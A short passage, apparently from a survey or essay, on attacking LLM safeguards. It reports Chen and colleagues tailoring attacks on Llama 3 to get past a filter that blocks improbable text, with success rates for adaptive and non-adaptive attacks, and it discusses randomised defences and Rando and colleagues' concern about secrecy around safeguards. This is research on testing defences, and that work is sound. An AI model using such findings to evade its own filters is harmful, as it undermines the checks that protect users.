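The advice to design attacks for the specific defence carried over almost unchanged. Chen and colleagues attacked Llama 3 behind a filter that blocks improbable text, and succeeded 88% of the time. When they designed the attack without accounting for the filter, the success rate fell to 8%. A longer version of the full attack reduced most of the non-random defences they tested to nearly 0% robustness.

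That advice came from older security practice, but the research on small perturbations showed how tests of neural networks in particular can mislead. When Chen and colleagues ran the same attack on defences that randomly altered the prompt, the defences kept 62% to 88% robustness. Chen and colleagues suspected that the randomness was only obstructing the attack, as it had with some image defences, so they also calculated certificates. The min-max objective and randomised smoothing also came to language models from this research.

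The history of computer security is a better guide than lp-norm research to the growing secrecy around LLM safeguards. Companies now combine several safeguards around an LLM and often do not publish how they work. Rando and colleagues acknowledged that this clearly protects users from harmful content, but warned that it also prevents outsiders from testing the system properly. They noted that keeping researchers away from other technologies had led to severe security breaches. Their warning draws on that history and would be just as strong without any research on lp-norm perturbations.
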